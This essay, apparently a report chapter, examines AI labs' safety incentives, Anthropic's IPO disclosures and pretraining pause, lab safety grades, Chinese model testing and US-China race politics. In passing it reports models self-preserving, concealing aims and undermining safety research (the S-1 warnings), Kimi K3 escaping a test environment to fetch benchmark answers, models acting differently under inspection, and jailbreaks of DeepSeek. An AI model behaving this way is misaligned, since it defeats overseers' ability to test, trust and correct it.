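Anthropic's prospectus, which became public on 26 October, warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risk warnings in a filing of roughly 300. Many of them are the usual ones about competition and regulation, but several are specific to AI:

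- Models might act harmfully, on a large scale and without human intervention, because their goals are wrong or because they try to preserve themselves.
- Claude writes a growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it.
- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, which may make their alignment harder to measure.
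- A catastrophe could cost more than the entire insurance industry is able to cover.

These prospectus warnings disclose more to the public than most labs have, but their legal purpose is to protect investors. US securities law lets shareholders sue a company whose prospectus omits important facts. A company that discloses a danger is harder to sue over it later, and disclosing the danger does not oblige the company to reduce it.

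Share prices are also a poor guide to the risk of extinction. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Suppose an investor believes it is 20% and is choosing between shares in Anthropic and shares in a supermarket. Both would be worthless if everyone died, so the investor would compare only what each might earn in the other 80% of cases. Selling Anthropic's shares can protect an investor from the losses of a costly lawsuit, but not from those of extinction.

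Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concluded from it that Anthropic would not slow down alone. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but the rest of its plan for pacing AI development depended on other labs doing the same.

### Six weeks without pretraining

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would continue if Anthropic was not satisfied by January.

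Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people, some of them senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months. It will try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones.

Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus was too pessimistic about short delays, because Anthropic slowed part of its work 11 days after its shares began trading, without waiting for anyone else. He may still be right about longer delays. Amodei continues to oppose stopping AI development, and called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

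The delay probably matters much less than its length suggests. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a forecast by the AI Futures Project that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can still run experiments and improve existing models while the large run waits. The 14-day rule would cause a longer delay. If Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more and more of the research, Lifland's model predicts that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

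Anthropic has also been speeding up. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, even with a six-week halt, Anthropic would make nearly 1.8 times as much progress in twelve months as at the old rate. On the day of the listing, Amodei compared its approach to driving at 90 miles an hour when it could drive at 200, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). On Lifland's figures, the measures announced so far would slow progress much less than that comparison implies.

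A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and been about to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic's stock market listing is a further deterrent, because shareholders can sue a public company whose chief executive misleads them about something important.

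The pause could be real and still cost Anthropic little. The company was short of compute in the third quarter, so postponing a large training run could free some chips for paying customers, if the chips suit both jobs. If so, the delay cost Anthropic less than it would have cost a lab with idle machines.

Safety critics want far more caution. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would require an agreement with China. He says AI research should pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's offices on the day it went public. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe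 lab.

One of StanislavKrym's readers defended Anthropic by arguing that if fast development goes well about 80% of the time when Anthropic leads but only 60% when someone else does, Anthropic would make the world more dangerous by dropping out. This is another instance of Tan's saviour premium, and every lab can believe that it is the safe one. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that Anthropic's presence makes its rivals hurry.

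The pressure on Anthropic to be more cautious seems to have come mainly from staff and outside critics rather than shareholders. Coxon's resignation in September started a debate across the industry, and Amodei's first essay on pacing was a response to it.

### Did investors reward the delay?

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on the morning of the announcement, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). They closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Counting only outstanding shares, the rise added roughly $190 billion to the company's value, about 25 times its revenue over six weeks. That is too large for the delay to be a convincing explanation, so the rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution.

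Nolan describes rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The stock market was closed, so Monday's opening price reflected two days of rumours as well as the essay. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours by then. On 5 December it and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. An investor who believed the rumours on 30 November might have bought the shares because Anthropic's technology looked more powerful, without caring about the delay.

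More than half of the day's gain came after the market opened, when the essay and the rumours were already public. The shares were also volatile, having fallen about 18% from their first trade on 19 November to the close before the announcement. After the jump they were still below that first price.

A better test would compare Anthropic's shares with those of other AI companies minute by minute, and would cover many safety announcements instead of one. The price rise is slight evidence against the idea that shareholders always punish a lab for slowing down. It can't show what they would do if a delay lasted a year or made Anthropic lose its lead.

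### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute's grades do not show that labs funded by a parent company's profits are more careful than labs that have to raise capital, which is what we would expect if investors' money were the main threat to caution. Seven experts assessed each company using evidence available up to 3 June 2026, before SpaceX or Anthropic sold shares to the public. The highest possible score is 4.3.

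| Lab | Main outside or parent funding at the time | Score | A weakness the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private investors | 2.66 | Gave up its promise to pause alone |
| OpenAI | Private investors | 2.28 | Leaders can overrule the safety advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | Parent's profits | 2.01 | No clear body can halt a release without executives |
| Meta | Parent's profits | 1.32 | The board has no specified power over releases |
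| xAI | SpaceX and private investors | 0.65 | Nobody has defined authority over safety decisions |

Labs with outside investors rank both highest and lowest, and the two that rely on advertising profits rank in the middle. Founders' values may explain the ranking better than funding does. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to give safety a higher priority, while the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Elon Musk controls xAI and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, so ordinary shareholders could not have forced either company to be careless.

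Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the six months before July, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers noticed a change in Meta's attitude to advanced AI after it reorganised its leadership, although its source of money had not changed.

Across the labs, reviewers found almost no genuinely independent checks on internal safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after many of its own staff had been using the model, so their findings could come too late if the danger arises from a model working inside the company. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the review panel, believes companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

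### Washington has pushed both ways

In 2026 the US government made American labs more cautious about hacking. In June, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. The government later lifted the restriction. It also asked OpenAI to limit its preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed the model, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

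The US government punished Anthropic for its caution about military use. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

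These interventions are consistent if the government wanted security rather than caution in general. It restrained a capability that enemies could use against American systems and objected to limits on what its own forces could do. Other American labs have also moved towards the military. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, although none needed defence contracts to survive.

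### What Chinese regulators test for

China checks public AI models before launch more systematically than the United States does, but mostly for unacceptable speech. Companies must assess a public chatbot before they register it. In February 2024 a national standards committee published detailed instructions for the assessment, and these instructions later became the basis of a national standard.

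The instructions list 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as content that undermines state power or national unity. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, harm to individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions. When it samples 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions.

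A 95% refusal rate may be enough for a government that wants to keep most users away from a banned subject, but it is much too low for requests for instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a person who tried 20 differently worded questions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

The committee did tell companies to pay attention to more severe dangers: models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and the use of AI to make malicious software and biological or chemical weapons. But it set no tests for these. A model's result on China's political checks therefore doesn't show whether the model is dangerous.

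China's content controls create some tools and practices that are useful for safety. A lab that has to screen its training data for banned material can use similar filters to remove instructions for making nerve agents. Registration gives officials practice in delaying launches and gets companies used to asking permission. Whether China applies these tools and practices to severe harms depends on what officials decide to look for. The controls also miss models that companies use only internally, where the greatest dangers may appear first.

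In October 2026 the government proposed more direct controls on AI hacking tools. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) describes draft export rules that would ban sales abroad of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities. Officials cited the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. As in Washington, the government acted on a severe harm because of national security concerns.

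### Voluntary frameworks and actual practice

China also has voluntary guidance on extreme risks. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, discusses the loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by an industry association.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the most detailed Chinese framework in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards, and "red lines", which a developer should not go beyond. When the laboratory tested leading Chinese and foreign models that summer, it found that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed a yellow line for biological and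 chemical risks. These results are more than a year old, and models have improved greatly since.

Concordia's surveys show that Chinese research on severe risks has grown faster than disclosure by companies. Concordia reported in 2025 that the number of Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year. But only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers it examined had published details of safety assessments in their research papers. The others may have tested their models privately, perhaps because regulators ask companies to report to the government rather than to the public.

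Progress since then looks limited. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted in December that Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, had said it was developing a plan for existential risk. By June 2026, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published safety frameworks of their own. One of the institute's reviewers described the companies' deference to the government as "complete passivity".

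Moonshot has since given a clearer example of caution. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and simulated training tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, while trying to preserve the model's general coding ability. It also trained a similar version with that material left in, so the effect of removing it can be measured. The table gives results from Moonshot's in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, as reported by Baptista and by Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

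| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot therefore still released a model far better at hacking than its previous one. Anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the missing skills back in, and Moonshot can't recall the weights.

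Baptista reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid advancing the "absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open model. The cuts fit that aim well, since they left the model about five points behind DeepSeek's open model, which it would otherwise have beaten by about five. But the standard depends on what competitors have already released, much like the weakened American pause pledges, so each time a less careful lab publishes a stronger model, Moonshot can publish one nearly as strong.

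Moonshot's reasons for doing this are unclear. The draft export rules had appeared about a week earlier, too late to influence most of the training, though the company could have known what officials were thinking. Moonshot also had reason to look responsible abroad. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and Kimi K3 had attracted unwelcome attention in August when it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot's investors had no obvious reason to object, because the released model remained very good at ordinary programming.

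### One set of grades for both countries

The Future of Life Institute assessed three Chinese companies on the same 37 indicators as the American ones. Zhipu scored 0.88, Alibaba 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47. The Chinese companies averaged 0.74 and the American companies 1.78, but the gap between Anthropic and xAI was about twice as large. Zhipu and Alibaba scored higher than xAI.

Funding does not explain the ranking of the three Chinese companies either. DeepSeek, which its founder was still funding when the reviewers examined it, came last. Zhipu, which had been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January, came first, though its lead over Alibaba is too small to be meaningful.

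Companies score higher on the index if they publish more. Ten of its indicators concern information sharing, and others depend on published frameworks or whistleblower policies. The institute admits it often can't tell whether a lab does little or just discloses little. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's questionnaire, while four of the five American companies did. To make the comparison fairer, the institute gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in China.

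Some Chinese companies do better in the part of the index that depends less on paperwork, which covers safety benchmarks, incidents and other current harms. Zhipu and Alibaba both got a C- there, close behind the C that OpenAI and Google DeepMind received. Meta and DeepSeek each got a D-, and xAI failed.

Models can do worse when tested directly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The center is part of a government competing with China, but DeepSeek's weights are public, so others could check the result. The result covers only DeepSeek's models from more than a year ago, and it is weak evidence about Moonshot, which the index also leaves out.

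Neither measure adjusts for how dangerous the models are. Chinese models have usually been some months behind American ones, so they may have needed fewer precautions. Releasing open weights calls for more precautions, since the developer loses control of the model once people have downloaded them. The grades are good evidence that leading American labs disclose and test more than leading Chinese ones, but weaker evidence that the average American lab accepts less danger.

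### Caution in a secret state programme

A government that built AGI itself would avoid several of the pressures on private labs. It would have no sales targets and no domestic competitor, and it could keep a dangerous model off the market for as long as it liked. It could also protect the weights with military security, one of the things Anthropic says it needs more time for.

But secrecy would remove most of the checks that have worked on private labs. Customers could not leave, and the institute's reviewers would have nothing to grade. Coxon could resign and criticise his employer in public, but someone who did that after working on a classified programme might go to prison. American courts sometimes dismiss cases that could expose state secrets, and Chinese courts offer even less protection against the state. Chinese labs would probably stop publishing weights and papers, which now let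 foreign researchers test their models.

Secrecy can also keep safety information from the people who need it. In 1983 Soviet engineers found that inserting the control rods into the type of reactor used at Chernobyl could briefly increase its power. The operators there did not understand this danger when they pressed the emergency shutdown button in April 1986, and the reactor exploded. Democratic governments have also concealed dangers. In December 1949 operators at the Hanford plutonium plant deliberately released radioactive iodine over part of Washington state in a military experiment, and the public did not learn of it until 1986.

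Treating AGI as a national-security priority would change what officials count as a failure. A lab's managers fear losing customers, whereas the head of a state programme might fear telling a president or party leader that the rival country had built AGI first. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that defence officials may see a developer's limits on the use of its models as an obstacle, even when they already find those models useful.

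Some secret programmes have been very careful. The US Navy has operated nuclear-powered ships since 1955 and reports that it has never had a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the reactor programme until 1982, insisted on strict training and inspections. He held positions in both the navy and the civilian atomic energy agency, so naval commanders could not easily overrule him on safety. A state AGI programme could copy that arrangement by giving its safety officials a separate chain of command.

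It would be harder to know whether the arrangement was working with AI than with reactors, because a model may behave differently when it is being inspected. Anthropic has warned investors that its models are getting better at concealing their objectives. Private labs can at least invite outsiders with different methods to look for what their own staff have missed. A secret programme would have to find such people among the few with security clearance, and allow them to report problems to someone who could stop the work.

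## How rivalry between companies becomes rivalry between governments

A state AGI programme would be part of international politics from the start, whereas private labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, compete mainly with one another. The labs' rivalry becomes a matter of foreign policy when they want something only a government can provide, such as lighter regulation, a defence contract or permission to build data centres abroad. In Washington, the threat from China has been a useful argument for all of these.

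### Lobbying that invokes China

In 2017 Altman asked for billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI, according to Transformer, which cites the New Yorker. To support the request, he told American intelligence officials that a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" had already begun. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. OpenAI instead raised billions from Microsoft and other investors.

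Defence contractors had more success with lobbying. Palantir, a software company, and Scale AI, which prepares training data, both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion during this period, and Scale won one worth $249 million. But the defence secretary had already called for closer work with technology companies in 2019, so the lobbying may have influenced which companies got the money more than the total amount.

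AI companies and their investors also use China as an argument against regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 advice to the Trump administration, including in its case for looser copyright rules on training data. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) had already described companies and security officials citing the race to oppose antitrust and privacy rules.

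The argument about beating China doesn't always work. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models, however people used them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws, although supporters had defended the ban partly as a way to beat China. The next month Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The fund has raised more than $100 million.

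### What officials learn from companies

US officials depend on the labs for much of what they know about unreleased models. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes an order from June 2026 that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The review is voluntary, so officials see a model late in its development, and only if its developer agrees. *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes a CNBC reporter who found the order slightly weaker than expected.

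Companies also supply governments with some of their officials and policies. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's main technology advisers, used to be a managing director at Scale AI. Zuckerberg proposed the September 2026 AI accord at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). His company was one of the signatories.

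Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry to groups in earlier rivalries that had privileged information, had a narrow interest in tough policies, and exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison fits some questions better than others. American officials can judge DeepSeek's models without OpenAI's help by downloading the weights and running their own tests. They depend much more on American labs to learn what those labs' unreleased models can do and how soon AGI might arrive. A lab that wants government help has a reason to predict that AGI will arrive soon.

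### Share prices, foreign customers and Gulf money

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value. President Trump called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call" for American industry. A low-cost Chinese chatbot might have worried him anyway, but the fall in share prices made the matter urgent.

*AI Arms Race 2.0*, also from the AI Now Institute, argues that talk of a race helps make large AI companies seem "too strategically important" to fail. But in November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout because other American labs would replace any that failed. Later that month he said that AI investment accounted for half of US economic growth and warned that a reversal would risk a recession. His comments suggest that the government might let one lab fail but would try hard to sustain AI investment.

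More Americans now have money at stake in the competition. SpaceX and Anthropic were together worth about $2.9 trillion at their offer prices in 2026, and anyone with a brokerage account can own shares in both. A Chinese competitor that undercuts them costs voters money. This gives politicians another reason to care about the competition, though there is little direct evidence that share prices have decided any particular foreign policy.

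Competition for foreign customers has affected policy more directly. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes between a military idea of winning, which favours keeping the best technology from third countries, and an economic one. Sacks took the economic view, saying that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". On this view, each foreign data centre that buys Nvidia's chips instead of Huawei's is a national success as well as a sale.

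Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, an important AI company in the United Arab Emirates, shows how a commercial deal can become diplomacy. When the two companies announced it in April 2024, they also gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. The deal gave Microsoft a partner in the region and benefited Washington because G42 had agreed to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its systems.

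Export restrictions can push foreign customers away from American suppliers. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* blames poorly communicated export controls for efforts abroad to replace American suppliers with local ones, even before the local ones are ready. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) notes that Huawei's chips appeal especially to countries without access to Western technology.

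The Gulf states are investors as well as customers. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX, an investment fund that has put money into OpenAI. In May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced a huge AI campus there, and OpenAI soon said it would be one of the users. In November the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state-owned company. Washington also wanted to keep both countries away from Huawei, so the investments may not be why it granted the licences, but an American official who refuses such a licence now risks upsetting an investor in an American lab.

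Anthropic changed its position on Gulf money because it needed capital. In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's next funding round, in September. Amodei still believed that democracies should control powerful AI, but refusing Gulf money would have put Anthropic at a disadvantage to competitors with access to it.

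### Did Washington need persuading?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that US-associated actors almost entirely constructed and promoted the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he adds that the actual AGI race is mainly between American companies. But "US-associated actors" includes soldiers, officials and scholars as well as executives. The lobbying record shows that companies used the story, though lobbyists tend to choose arguments their audience already believes. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. Altman therefore only had to ask for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

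The US government also had security reasons. The Biden administration introduced its chip controls in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and they hurt some of America's most valuable companies. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which opposes the controls, estimates that they have disrupted the chip industry at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. A government that only did what companies wanted would not have imposed these controls. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, one of the officials behind them explains that the United States and its allies have an advantage in chipmaking, which they can use only until China learns to make its own chips.

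Those officials did listen to outsiders, though many had nothing to sell. Transformer traces the officials' thinking partly to RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre. Both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was concerned with global catastrophes and had close links to Anthropic. The foundation, since renamed, is Transformer's main funder, so Transformer had some reason to play down this influence.

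Events in September 2026 suggest that Washington does not simply repeat what the labs say. Amodei, Altman and Musk asked the industry to slow down. Two days later, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Trump and his allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving.

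Trump still had some support in the industry. In August Zuckerberg had written about the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". But three of the best-known people in American AI could not talk the president out of a race that some of them had helped to promote. Companies probably made the fear of China stronger and more focused on AGI, but they did not create it and cannot now end it.

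### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

In his September essay, Amodei argued that American companies can safely slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. If they slow down more, he wrote, labs associated with the Chinese Communist Party might take the lead and be less careful about alignment. If their AI did work as intended, China could use it to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In a 2024 essay, he had proposed that an alliance of democracies restrict its rivals' access to chips, build a superior AI-enhanced military and offer the rivals a share of AI's benefits if they cooperated.

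This argument suits Anthropic because it supports limits on the company's Chinese competitors, but Amodei seems to believe it. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars of revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies. Amodei has, however, changed his mind about the race itself. In 2017 he warned that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

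His rule allows more caution than it seems. The best Chinese models are about two to three months behind when they are released, so if Chinese labs kept going at full speed, a six-week slowdown would use up half to two-thirds of the lead. But those labs would probably slow down too, as the follower does in Gan's model when it has less left to copy.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but finds the rest of the argument vague. A country can lead in language models and still be behind in robots, factories or energy, and a better model wins a war only if it gives an army an ability the enemy can't counter. Bauschard also points out that Amodei is inconsistent, because he warns that advanced AI may escape human control but assumes, when he discusses China, that it will obey whichever government owns it.

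A more serious problem is that the lead could provoke the war it is supposed to prevent. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were about to reach AGI, they might attack while they still could, perhaps against Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips. The Cairo Review raises the same concern. Rendall and colleagues think such an attack is unlikely for now, because both countries have nuclear weapons and leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think it would become much more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly, so the danger would be greatest just as the policy was succeeding.

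Amodei could correctly answer that a Chinese lead would put the United States in the same position. That is a good argument for keeping up with China, but a weaker one for seeking a lead so large that China has nothing left to bargain with.

The argument also assumes that democratic institutions would restrain whoever controlled the technology. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. Tech Policy Press' *Discourse About the AI Race Is Devolving Into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* casts doubt on whether people harmed by American AI could rely on the courts if a president threatened to ignore their rulings.

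### Selling chips to the rival

Nvidia and Anthropic both say they want America to win, but they ask the government for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. Nvidia has called the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's position matches its commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs that would use them.

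In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier export controls. Nvidia said the decision would cost it $5.5 billion. In July its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, and within days Nvidia announced that the government would allow the sales. The government later arranged to take a share of the revenue, which gave it a financial interest in sales to its main rival.

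Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change partly to American technology companies looking abroad for new profits. Sacks also made a strategic argument for it, that China would have less reason to build its own chips if Chinese developers depended on American ones. The idea of a race therefore raises the stakes of government policy without determining what that policy should be, and companies then compete to define what winning means.

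### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers, but it still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept, and Anthropic refused two days later. Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and his department then ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

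Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

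That reasoning could apply to almost any company that runs and updates its own models. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The September ruling still stood when Morse's article appeared on 20 November.

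The Pentagon did not force Anthropic to build weapons, and the company's listing in November shows that it could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. A smaller lab might have given in. Anthropic believed that America must stay ahead of China, but it was still not a compliant supplier and disagreed with the government about what the military could do with its product.

### From American controls to Chinese subsidies

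China set up a national fund in 2014 to develop its own chip industry, eight years before the United States imposed its first broad export controls on AI chips. The controls made self-sufficiency more urgent and easier to justify at home. In May 2024 the government started the fund's third phase with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), about as much as the first two phases combined.

Some of this money has since reached AI labs. The chip fund is a major backer of the national AI fund, which the Chinese government created in January 2025, days after the United States announced new worldwide limits on chip exports. China must have been planning the AI fund before then, so it was not simply a response. In 2026 the AI fund invested in DeepSeek. A policy meant to hold back Chinese AI thus helped enlarge a pool of state money, some of which reached one of China's leading labs, though most of the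 support has gone to chips.

Remarks meant for an American audience can also affect Chinese policy. In July 2025 Lutnick defended the H20 sales by saying that Washington wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found his comments insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. The Chinese government also summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied. UTS thought the signal mattered more than whether the allegation was true, and expected China to push harder for self-sufficiency.

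Huawei gains from China's push for domestic chips much as American labs gain from fear of China. Each new American restriction on chip exports removes a competitor from Huawei's home market and strengthens the company's case for state support. Chinese labs have different interests, because they want the best chips they can get.

Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tougher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere. By May 2025 China had restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals that American and allied manufacturers need. The rivalry had spread from AI to industries that had no part in it, such as electric cars.

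American rhetoric also hinders Chinese advocates of caution. In July 2025 the Trump administration declared a race for global dominance in the first line of its AI plan, published just as China was holding its main AI conference in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, an American scholar of Chinese technology policy, told Transformer that one Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

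### How each government reads the other's labs

A Chinese analyst can learn a lot about American AI from public sources. Anthropic's filings show how much compute it has ordered and when payment is due. Its customers can test its models, and its former employees can criticise it in the press. But these sources don't show what a lab's best internal model can do. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead.

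When AI development is visible, a rival that sees nothing alarming has reason to relax. Suppose, for illustration, that Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that the United States is sprinting to AGI. If a sprint by private labs would leave visible signs nine times in ten, seeing none should lower Beijing's estimate to about 2%. If a secret state programme would leave signs only half the time, seeing none should lower the estimate to only 11%. Secrecy can therefore keep a rival afraid even when no sprint is under way.

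Governments find it harder to bargain over private labs than over their own projects. An American president can promise that the government won't build AGI in secret, but can't make the same promise for Google or OpenAI without legal authority over what they train, and a court could later strike down any restriction. The Pentagon dispute would not reassure Beijing either. It shows that an American lab can refuse its own military, but also that the military wants AI without the lab's limits and will punish a company for insisting on them.

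A state programme has someone in charge who can negotiate. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers. Each government owned its launchers and could count the other's by satellite. The Soviet Union also signed a treaty banning biological weapons that year, but then built an enormous secret programme to make them, partly behind a supposedly civilian drug organisation, Biopreparat. Western governments did not learn the programme's full scale until a scientist defected in 1989. AI software is easier to hide than a missile silo, though the data centres that train the largest models are not.

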